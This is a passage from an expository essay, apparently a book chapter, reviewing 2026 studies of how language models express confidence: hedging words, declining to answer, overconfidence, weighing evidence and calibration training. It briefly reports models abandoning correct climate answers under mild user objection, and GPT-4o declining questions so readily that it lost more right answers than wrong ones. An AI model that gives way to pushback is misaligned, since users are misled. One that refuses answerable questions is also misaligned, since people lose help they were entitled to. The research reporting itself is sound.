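If a model always used "perhaps" where most people would say "almost certainly", the word would still be useful, because readers could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one uncertainty marker per sentence when uncertain.

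They measured a model's internal confidence in each sentence as the share of repeated replies that did not contradict it (the fourth method above). For each marker, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its "probably" would stand for 0.7 on that set of questions. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

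The table shows four of their measures for some of the models. The first two columns give the average error from using a marker's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, on the same set of questions or on a different one. Spread is the standard deviation of the markers' averages within a set of questions, divided by their mean. The last column shows how similarly the markers rank from one set to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

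| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Spread of markers | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Someone who had learned what GPT-5's markers meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by an average of 26 percentage points on another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the average error would be only 12 points, partly because its markers all stood for nearly the same confidence, which made them easy to predict. If their mean were 0.80, a spread of 0.08 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6 points, which leaves little room for "probably" and "possibly" to mean different things. Liu and Cohan checked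 that the models' internal confidence did vary, generally over the whole range from 0 to 1, so there were differences for the markers to express.

The high agreement in ranking is also misleading. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Most models showed a clear fall, though Qwen3 1.7B hardly changed. So the agreement comes mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A reader can reasonably take any hedge as a mild warning, but has little reason to read much into which hedge the model chose.

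The confidence a marker expresses also depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-5's markers tended to go with higher internal confidence on question sets it answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.63. Its "probably" may therefore express more confidence on an easy question than on a hard one. As with the earlier chemistry and history questions, a reader has to know how well the model does on the subject before the word is of much use.

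People also use these words inconsistently. Liu and Cohan acknowledge that usage varies with culture, language and context, and a person who took the same test might also do badly. But someone reading a human expert often knows something about the expert and the subject, and can ask what "probably" meant. If they ask a chatbot, they get more text, which may not match its internal confidence any better than the first answer did.

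The study also compares a model's wording only with how much its replies agree, not with whether they are true. If a model repeats the claim about the Great Wall of China in every sample and leaves out "probably", its wording matches its confidence but still misleads the reader.

### Confidence and the decision to decline

The experiments on guessing left open whether models contain signals good enough for deciding when to decline a question. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for such signals and tested whether the signals affect what a model does. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice. Each model first had to pick one of four answers, so that its confidence could be measured before it had the option to decline. It then got the same questions with a fifth option for not answering. The researchers warned in the prompt that some questions might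 have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which ones much better than the alternatives that the researchers tried, which were the difficulty of the question, how well retrieved information matched it, and features of its wording. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these. They describe the probability of declining by a logistic curve. Leaving out a small correction for difficulty, it is roughly

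P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.87 × (*c* − 0.77))),

where *c* is GPT-4o's confidence. At a confidence of 0.77 the model is equally likely to answer or decline. At 0.50 it declines about 79 per cent of the time. But it still declines about 29 per cent of the time at 0.95, so the curve is too gradual to work like a firm rule.

GPT-4o did not use this option well, at least when prompted that it was better to be safe than sorry. The share of right answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0 per cent, and the share of wrong answers from 36.3 to 13.4 per cent. It gave up about 34 right answers per hundred questions to avoid about 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. The two-answer check in the previous section, by contrast, removed more wrong answers than right ones. Accuracy rose only from 63.7 per cent on all questions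 to 69.1 per cent on those GPT-4o chose to answer. Since its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 90 per cent, a program that declined the questions with the lowest probabilities should have done considerably better.

To test whether confidence causes a model to answer, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 25 questions on which it had been confident and 25 on which it had not, and computed the difference between its average activity on the two groups. Adding this difference to its activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. Gemma declined to answer 66.5 per cent of questions with the largest subtraction and 7.0 per cent with the largest addition. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

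This shows that the researchers found something inside Gemma that controls whether it declines, but it is less clear that this is confidence. They sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to the fifth option, so the difference in activity may partly reflect a tendency to choose that option. They also report that a shift in probability from the fifth option to the real answers accounted for 67 per cent of the effect. But a model that always picks its most probable option will decline exactly when that is the fifth option, so this shift is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. A stronger test would take the two groups from the first round, where there was no fifth option. Kumaran and colleagues used the second round to measure confidence where it guides the decision, which is reasonable but makes the result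 harder to interpret.

In the last part, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. They declined more often when the threshold was higher and when their confidence in the first round had been low. But this behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions at every threshold below 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They also excluded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it had declined only 4 per cent of the questions in the second round, so the results describe models that are fairly willing to decline.

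In all four models, the stated confidence ratings predicted which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The ratings were a poorer guide than token probabilities to whether an answer was right, but they were still informative. Kumaran and colleagues think that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal signal.

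### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to correct the numbers afterwards, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o's scores. But like printing "70 per cent" after every answer, this can improve calibration without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A developer could do the same for words by recording how often a model is right when it writes "probably" and showing that figure to the reader. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a single figure for each word would often be wrong, because the accuracy each word stands for changes with the questions. A better system might find the past questions most similar to the new one and use the model's record on those. This would help where a model's accuracy varies by subject. But it would need enough similar questions with known answers, and it would be weakest on unusual questions, where readers need it most.

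Changing the prompt has had mixed results. In earlier research, telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty brought their wording closer to human readers' expectations. Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models and found that it made the markers less distinct. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. So the prompt can bring wording closer to readers' expectations on average while making the choice of marker less informative.

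Developers can also reward calibrated confidence during training. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible reward is

*y* − (*c* − *y*)².

The first part rewards being right, and the second penalises confidence that is far from the outcome. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *c*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. With a 70 per cent chance, for example, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 per cent and 0.25 for stating 90 per cent. The first part is necessary because a model could otherwise avoid any penalty by giving absurd answers with a confidence of zero. When *c* = *p*, the average reward from both parts together is *p*², so the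 model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This reward favours confidence that separates right from wrong answers, but not always enough to rank the more useful model higher. Among the four invented models in the earlier table, the one that gives 100 per cent when right and 0 when wrong has no penalty. The model that gives 95 per cent when right and 85 per cent when wrong has an average penalty of about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.21 of the model that gives 70 per cent every time. The 95/85 model's confidence is far more useful, because a reader could use it to find every mistake, but a developer who looks only at the reward would choose the model that always gives 70 per cent.

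Such a reward also requires questions whose answers someone can check. Researchers have to measure whether the honesty carries over from training questions to the ones users ask. The large differences between sets of questions in Liu and Cohan's study are a reason not to assume that it does.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Most people use chatbots without asking for a confidence score, and the answers rarely express doubt unprompted. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but the models tried to answer every question and rarely responded that they did not know. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are smaller and cheaper than their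 developers' best models.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

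The five chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. The right answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave that answer on some days and 2022 on others.

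Asking a question every day is much like measuring confidence by repeated samples. Suppose a chatbot answered 2025 on 49 of the 70 days and 2022 on the other 21. Its confidence in 2025 by that measure would be 0.7. But a user who asks once sees only one of the answers, as with DeepSeek's three birthdays. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the answers come in the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet. Even a user who got the right year would have had weak grounds for believing it on the chatbot's word alone, since the chatbot might have given the wrong year the next day.

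A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer, because the facts may have changed. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, so a chatbot that had named Starmer early that month needed to change its answer. TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. Better evidence can also change an answer. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles on those claims, and again afterwards. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days and often cited the articles. This is closer to how a person backs up an opinion with reasons, because the new answer had support that the old one lacked.

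Other changes have no such support. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a study by University College London for UNESCO, in which users repeatedly disputed correct answers about climate science. All 15 models eventually accepted some false claims, and their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Models that abandon correct answers this easily resemble the guide to Larissa who has only a right opinion.

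Full Fact can't always tell from its daily questions which kind of change took place. A chatbot may give a new answer because its search returned different pages, because its developer updated it, or because the program drew different tokens. The cause is easier to find when the reply rests on figures that someone can check. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers worked out that it had started from 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted 2,316 for July. The subtraction was correct, but it left the arrivals on 1 August in the total. The fact-checkers could find the mistake because they could reconstruct the reason for Gemini's answer.

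A consistent answer can also be poorly supported. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although this had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A chatbot that gave the old figure on all 70 days would have been perfectly consistent, so asking it again would not have exposed the error. With a date and a source beside the figure, the reader would at least have known what to check.

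## Hidden objects and coin tosses: certainty when the evidence is known exactly

The experiments on short questions compared a model's confidence with its accuracy, but could not compare it with the model's evidence, because nobody knows exactly what the training text contained about, say, the winner of an engineering prize. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a situation involving a pencil or a coin and putting all the evidence about it in the prompt. They can then work out how much certainty that evidence justifies and check whether the model is more or less certain than that.

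When the evidence is known exactly, we can catch answers that are right by luck, which a test of accuracy would mark as correct. If a pencil is in one of two boxes and the evidence favours neither, a model that always answers "It is in the blue box" will be right about half the time, but every answer will be more certain than the evidence justifies.

### A pencil in one of three boxes

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave 450 short stories to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one of them, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. The model should answer that the pencil *is* in the blue box if the prompt rules out the other two, and that it *might* be there if the prompt rules out only the white one. The evidence settled the question in 150 of the stories and left it open in 300.

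The model answered in three formats. In the first, it completed a sentence that began with the name of the object, so it had to choose a verb such as "is" or "might". In the second, the researchers told it to write "I don't know" if it could not determine the answer. In the third, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as uncertain.

Qwen3-4B was consistently certain when the evidence settled the question. When the evidence left the question open, the model was wrongly certain in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words, 27 per cent when it could abstain and 80 per cent when it gave a number. The 14 per cent excludes 61 replies that listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues. Including them lowers the figure to 11 per cent.

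The stories were the same in all three formats. The model wrote "might" so often that its processing almost certainly registered the missing clue in most cases, but this information rarely affected the score. The numerical format may exaggerate the difference, because the model had to write its score before answering, so a 5 could mean it was certain that nobody could tell where the pencil was. Even so, a user would learn almost nothing from a score that is 5 in nearly every case.

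### Certainty as the default

The researchers used transcoders to find out how the model chooses between "is" and "might". Transcoders are additional networks trained to reproduce part of a model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "not" or expressions of possibility. The researchers measured how much more active each feature was in one kind of story than in the other, and how strongly it pushed the next word towards "is" or "might".

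Most of the activity came from features shared by both kinds of story, and these features also produced most of the push towards "is". Features that were more active when the evidence settled the question added almost nothing to that push. But the push towards "might" came mainly from a small group of features specific to uncertain stories, and 15 of them supplied half of the direct effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that doubt has to override it.

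On this account, the model should make errors when the override is too weak, and its activity fits that prediction. The uncertainty features made up about 30 per cent of the total activity when the model correctly wrote "might", but 17 per cent when it wrongly wrote "is". Fewer than half of those features were active when it made this error.

The researchers then changed the strength of the 20 most important uncertainty features while the model was writing. Multiplying their activity by 1.5 corrected 23 of 34 errors in words, and multiplying it by 2.5 corrected 32. On stories where the model had correctly expressed doubt, halving the features' strength left it doing so in only 39 per cent of cases, and switching them off left it doing so in none. Switching off either the top 20 certainty features or 20 random features made no difference to the definite answers.

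The table shows how well the boost worked in each format, with the features at three times their normal strength.

| How the model answered | Wrongly certain | Errors | Corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 14% | 34 | 32 |
| By answering or abstaining | 27% | 82 | 30 |
| By a number from 1 to 5 | 80% | 241 | 1 |

The researchers had selected the features for their effect on "might" and "could", but boosting them also produced "I don't know" in 30 cases. It also raised accuracy on the uncertain stories in other languages, from 44 to 57 per cent in Italian and from 64 to 71 per cent in Chinese. The boost hardly affected the scores because the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those errors.

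This is good evidence that the features control whether Qwen3-4B expresses doubt. It is weaker evidence that boosting them can make the model's certainty fit its evidence, because the researchers applied the boost only to stories the model had got wrong, and a developer would not know in advance which answers to change. A change that made the model write "might" in every story would also correct all of these errors, but it would cause errors in the 150 stories where "is" was right.

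A further test suggests that the boost adds doubt selectively. The researchers fixed the features at the levels they had in the uncertain stories, or up to five times higher, and asked the model whether someone could do various probable and improbable things. Its answers about improbable actions became steadily less certain as the boost increased. For probable actions the effect was small, and the most certain answers did not change. But in some answers the model seems to have changed the subject. Asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, it first replied that this was certainly possible, and after the boost it called the scenario unusual and impractical. Both replies can be correct, and the second is not really less certain.

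The study covers one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. Earlier research has found less overconfidence in larger models and in models that reason before answering, so the error rates and the mechanism may not carry over to them.

### One head in two tosses, twenty in forty

The boxes test only whether the evidence is complete. Evidence can also be stronger or weaker, which is easier to study with a coin. Suppose an observer has no idea how biased a coin is, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the observer should give heads on the next toss a probability of

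*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the share of heads the observer would have seen if there had been one extra head and one extra tail. After one head in two tosses, the probability is 2/4, or 0.5. After twenty heads in forty, it is 21/42, which is also 0.5. If the next toss comes up heads, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or 0.51, because it is based on much more evidence.

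Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Asking a model for its confidence reveals only the content. Finding the weight requires supplying new evidence and seeing how far the prediction moves. This is a more precise version of contradicting a model to see whether it gives up a belief, because here we can calculate how far the prediction should move.

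Suppose an ideal observer first sees 64 tosses and then 16 more. The table shows its predictions for the next toss.

| First 64 tosses | Then 4 heads in 16 | Then 12 heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads | 21/82 = 0.26 | 29/82 = 0.35 |
| 48 heads | 53/82 = 0.65 | 61/82 = 0.74 |

Raising the share of heads in the old tosses from 25 to 75 per cent raises the prediction by 32/82, or 0.39. This is 0.78 of the change in the share. Raising the share in the new tosses by the same amount raises the prediction by 8/82, which is 0.195 of the change. Li and colleagues call these two numbers *a* and *S* and estimate them by fitting

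prediction = *c* + *a* × (old share of heads) + *S* × (new share of heads).

If there are *m* new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

For the ideal observer, this weight is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, the number of old tosses. The new tosses count for too much if the weight is lower and too little if it is higher.

A model could arguably start with a stronger opinion than the formula assumes, since people expect coins to be roughly fair. This would affect its predictions but not its weight, because an opening opinion worth *w*₀ tosses divides both *a* and *S* by the same total, *w*₀ + *n* + *m*, which cancels. A model could also count recent tosses more heavily if the coin might have changed, but in the prompt the probability of heads is fixed and the tosses are independent.

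### The same 64 tosses, listed and summarised

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt either listed every toss in order, as a string of Hs and Ts, or gave only the totals, such as 48 heads in 64 tosses. Both forms contain the same evidence about the next toss, so both should have a weight of 64.

The 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, but across the nine models their weight ranged from 20 to 53 when they were listed and from 9 to 151 when they were summarised. The weight also depended on whether the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred, though an ideal observer would base both answers on the same belief. The table gives the weights for five of the models.

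| Model | Next toss: listed | Next toss: summarised | Next hundred: listed | Next hundred: summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

When asked about a hundred tosses, Qwen3.5-397B gave 16 new tosses more weight than the 64 in the summary. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same summary as much weight as more than twice the number of tosses it described. On average, larger models were no closer to weighting the summary as 64 tosses, although the three largest gave listed and summarised tosses similar weights when asked about the next toss.

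A simpler comparison gives a similar result without fitting any equation. The researchers chose cases where a model's predictions from a list of 64 tosses and from a summary of them agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both versions. In four of the six smaller models, the prediction from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the prediction from the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the prediction from the list moved 2.5 times as far as the prediction from the summary. Qwen3-32B was the only one in which both moved equally far. A user who saw only the first predictions could not have told the two versions apart, much as someone following Plato's two guides could not tell them apart until they were challenged.

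Some of the weights are averages over very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and asked to predict the next hundred tosses, 74 per cent of its answers repeated the old share of heads and ignored the new tosses, while many of the others combined the two sets. Its weight of 100 therefore does not describe any single answer, and a user who asked once would probably have got one that ignored the new tosses.

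Even the position of the new tosses affected the models' predictions. The researchers either put 16 new tosses on a separate line, labelled as new, or added them to the end of the existing line of 64. An ideal observer's prediction would respond with a slope of 0.20 in both cases. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next symbol in the sequence, its slope was 0.36 with a separate line and zero with a continued one. For Qwen3-8B, the slopes were 0.71 and 0.08.

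After testing the smaller models, the researchers fixed seven predictions about the larger ones in advance. Predictions about whether the form of the evidence and the question would change the weight held in five of six cases, but predictions about how they would change it held in only three of the eight cases that could be judged. So it seems fairly safe to expect the form of the evidence to matter in models of this kind, but not to predict the direction of its effect.

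### Evidence that the model has to read again

Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out a new prediction from the text in front of them each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. The prediction's weight depends on what the model recovers from that text. A summary gives the share of heads directly, so a quick answer can use it and leave out the number of tosses.

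Two further experiments support this. The first prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses when it made its prediction. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so its representations of them could have held a running count. But the prediction kept only 34 per cent of its dependence on the earlier tosses and 29 per cent of its weight.

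In the second experiment, the researchers changed a model's internal activity so that it gave the prediction it would normally give after more heads or more tails. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses left at most 12 per cent of this change in one and 24 per cent in the other, while a belief that came from real tosses kept a little over 40 per cent of its effect. The change remained when the researchers replaced the new tosses with a passage about a town library, so the evidence had removed it and not just the extra text. However, in Qwen3.8-27B the artificial change lasted at least as well as a real belief. This model is newer and has a different architecture, which carries some information forward in a running state, and the experiment cannot show which difference explains the result.

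This matters in practice because some chatbots save space by replacing a long conversation with a summary. If the summary keeps a conclusion but changes its weight, the chatbot may give the same answer as before but react differently to the next piece of evidence. Including the number of observations may not solve this, because every summary in the experiment included it.

### When the model writes the counts down

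Reasoning before the answer removed most of the problem. Li and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B write out their reasoning and then asked them about the next toss. Without reasoning, these models gave 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 when the tosses were listed and 16 to 107 when they were summarised. With reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 in both forms. In at least 94 per cent of cases, the models added the old and new counts in their written reasoning and calculated a single share.

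Most of the weakness was in the counting. In one case Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27, applied the formula correctly to the wrong number and answered 41 per cent instead of 42. After a list of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, 64 to 79 per cent of the answers matched the true counts, compared with 94 to 99 per cent after a summary. When a miscount would lead to a different answer, the model nearly always gave the answer that followed from its own count. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 179 of 183 cases. A reader who has the reasoning and the list can find such a mistake by recounting the heads.

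This resembles Socrates's remedy for opinions that run away, because the model's prediction now comes with a written reason, and its confidence roughly matches what that reason justifies. It is also a special case, since a count sums up everything relevant about the tosses and any reader can check it, while most questions have no such number. When the prompt only reported what a source had said about the coin, there was nothing to count, and the models' reasoning followed several rules. Some of it used only the new tosses, and some combined them with the source's report according to the source's past accuracy.

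The researchers also tested three commercial models, for which they could see the replies but not the internal probabilities. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were listed or summarised, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol gave the listed tosses a weight of 67 to 72 but the summarised ones only 39 to 49. The large errors in the open models therefore do not show that the strongest systems of 2026 have the same problem, and two of them had very little of it on this task.

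The reason is less clear. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, and it reasoned before nearly all its answers. Gemini did so for only 5 per cent of the prompts, but nobody outside Google can see what else happens before it replies. The commercial models also received the question in a different position, which alone can change the result. In the main test of the next toss, Qwen3-235B weighed lists and summaries about equally, but it gave summaries 2.7 times the weight of lists when the question was in the same position as for the commercial models. The three largest open models are all Qwen models, so the finding that size does not help comes mostly from one developer's models. All these results concern coins, for which the right formula appears in many textbooks.

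### "Someone said that"

Much of what people and chatbots learn comes from what somebody said. With the coin, we can calculate how far to discount a report. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise tells us nothing, and it reports that the probability of heads is *s*, the prediction should be

*rs* + (1 − *r*)/2.

If the source reports 0.25 and is right 95 per cent of the time, the prediction should be 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.26. If it is right 55 per cent of the time, the prediction should be about 0.36, closer to an even chance. Qwen3-32B wrote out the first calculation when Li and colleagues allowed it to reason. Without reasoning, the models discounted a poor source too little. When a source with 55 per cent accuracy raised its reported rate by 50 percentage points, the predicted share of heads should have risen by 27.5 points. It rose by 41 points in Qwen3-32B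 and by the full 50 in Gemma-3-27B, as if the source were always right.

In everyday cases nobody states how accurate the speaker is. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) examined how models treat the same sentence when it is presented as a fact and when it is presented as an anonymous report. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained. Learning that there is a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain seem less likely, but an anonymous report of the festival should have a smaller effect.

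Jhang took 240 pairs of a situation and a hypothesis from an existing collection. For each pair, people had written one sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. A model first estimated the probability of the hypothesis from the situation alone. In separate conversations, it then gave a new estimate after reading one of these sentences, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang measured how far the estimate moved in the right direction. If one sentence raises it from 60 to 80 per cent and the other lowers it from 60 to 45, the average movement is 17.5 points.

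Each of the 15 configurations tested was a model with particular settings. When the prompt presented the sentence as a fact, the estimates in every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The movement was clearly smaller in 13 configurations when the prompt presented the sentence as a report, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The table shows six of the configurations. Reversals are estimates that moved in the wrong direction.

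| Model | Movement after a fact | Reduction after a report | Reversals after a fact | Reversals after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

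The models therefore distinguish hearsay from fact to some degree. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved about a fifth less on average for hearsay, which is what we would expect if it treated the report as true four times in five and ignored it otherwise. Nobody can say whether a fifth is the right discount, because that depends on how reliable the speaker is, which the prompt leaves out. The people who wrote the sentences also recorded only the direction in which each should move an estimate, so Jhang doesn't claim that the models update too much or too little.

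The discount for reports was also uneven. OLMo-2's estimates rose by 14.4 points when a supporting sentence was presented as fact, but by only 4.7 when the same sentence was presented as a report. Sentences that counted against a hypothesis lowered its estimates by about 26 points in either form. GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly the reverse, discounting mainly the reports that counted against a hypothesis. Either pattern is hard to justify with a general view about anonymous speakers, though Jhang noticed the patterns only after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

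Because reversals became more common, Jhang concludes that a report changes the direction of movement rather than only shrinking it. This may be too strong for the small models. When Jhang gave them the same prompt twice, Qwen3-8B's estimates differed by 9.6 points on average and OLMo-2's by 7.7. If the typical movement shrinks and this random variation stays the same, more estimates will move in the wrong direction by chance. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose repeated estimates differed by only 2.3 points.

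How a model was asked for a probability also affected how closely its estimate followed the evidence. Models often gave estimates of at most 5 or at least 95 per cent, which leaves little room for further evidence to move them. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme estimates from 30 to 4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 5 per cent for OLMo-2. But their estimates also followed the evidence less. The average movement after a model was given a fact fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B and from about 20 to 6.3 for OLMo-2. It fell by only 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, and there was no clear fall for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

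### Training confidence to change with the evidence

Developers might be able to train a model to adjust its confidence to its evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, propose a standard for this called evidence-state calibration. An evidence state is a question and the evidence available at a given moment. Before the model answers, its confidence should equal its chance of answering correctly from that state, and when new evidence changes that chance, its confidence should change by the same amount.

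Ordinary calibration does not require a model's confidence to follow the evidence within a problem. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 20 per cent of the time from the medical history alone and 80 per cent of the time with the blood tests as well. If it reports 50 per cent confidence in both states, it is perfectly calibrated on average, since half of its answers are right. But its confidence gives a doctor no reason to order the tests. The squared difference between confidence and the chance of success is 0.3², or 0.09, in each state. Li, Shung and Stadie prove that such an error always splits into two parts, one from misjudging how hard a problem is on average and the other from failing to follow the evidence within the problem. In this example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.09.

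Their training method, SuffiCE, has three steps:

- They prepare several versions of each problem with different evidence. For medical cases, each version has the patient's history and some combination of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For questions that require three facts from Wikipedia, the versions range from no supporting paragraphs to all three. Irrelevant paragraphs fill the gaps, so the model can't judge its evidence by the amount of text.
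- A fixed copy of the model answers each version several times, and they record the share of correct answers.
- They ask the model to choose between answering now, A, and seeking more information, S. Its confidence is the probability it gives to A as opposed to S, and they train this probability to match the share of correct answers.

If that share is *q* and the confidence is *c*, the training reduces

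−*q* log *c* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *c*),

which is smallest when *c* = *q*, like the squared penalty described earlier. The confidence is a probability inside the model, so a user would see it only if the software displayed it or used it to decide when to ask for more information.

The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on the Wikipedia questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The last column measures how closely changes in confidence followed changes in the success rate, with 1 being a perfect match. Rescaling adjusts the untrained model's confidence with a fixed formula, without changing which states it is more confident about.

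| Source of confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Match with changes in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's probability of A | 0.182 | 74% | 0.27 |
| Number the model states | 0.203 | 68% | 0.35 |
| Untrained probability, rescaled | 0.123 | 74% | 0.42 |
| SuffiCE | 0.092 | 83% | 0.72 |

Li, Shung and Stadie report improvements for all four models they trained, on the Wikipedia questions and two medical datasets, with Brier scores up to 60 per cent lower than those of the untrained models. Rescaling alone achieves much of that improvement. For Kimi K2.6, a large open model, the Brier score on hospital cases fell from 0.219 to 0.124 with rescaling alone and to 0.105 with SuffiCE. But rescaling left the AUROC on those cases at 69 per cent, while SuffiCE raised it to 84. The additional training therefore mostly helped the model distinguish states where it would succeed from those where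 it would fail.

Training on complete evidence alone gave worse results on every measure, which supports the idea that a model needs to be trained on the same problem with different evidence. The method requires many problems with known answers and evidence that researchers can divide into parts. The confidence estimates it produces are also specific to the model that gave the trial answers, because the same evidence may be enough for one model and too little for another.

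SuffiCE also sets a different target from the coin experiment, where the researchers calculated how much the tosses supported a prediction. SuffiCE counts evidence as sufficient if the model answers correctly, for whatever reason. A reliabilist could accept that as warrant. But if a model had memorised one of the Wikipedia answers during pretraining, it would answer correctly even when given three irrelevant paragraphs, and the training would teach it to be confident without any supporting evidence in the prompt.

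## Medical claims: evidence strength that models do not state

For coin tosses, a formula gives the certainty that the evidence justifies. No such formula exists for the claim that a drug prevents strokes, but experts have systems for grading how strongly research supports such claims. Researchers can use these grades to test whether a language model can identify weak evidence and whether its answers state that the evidence is weak.

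### How experts grade evidence

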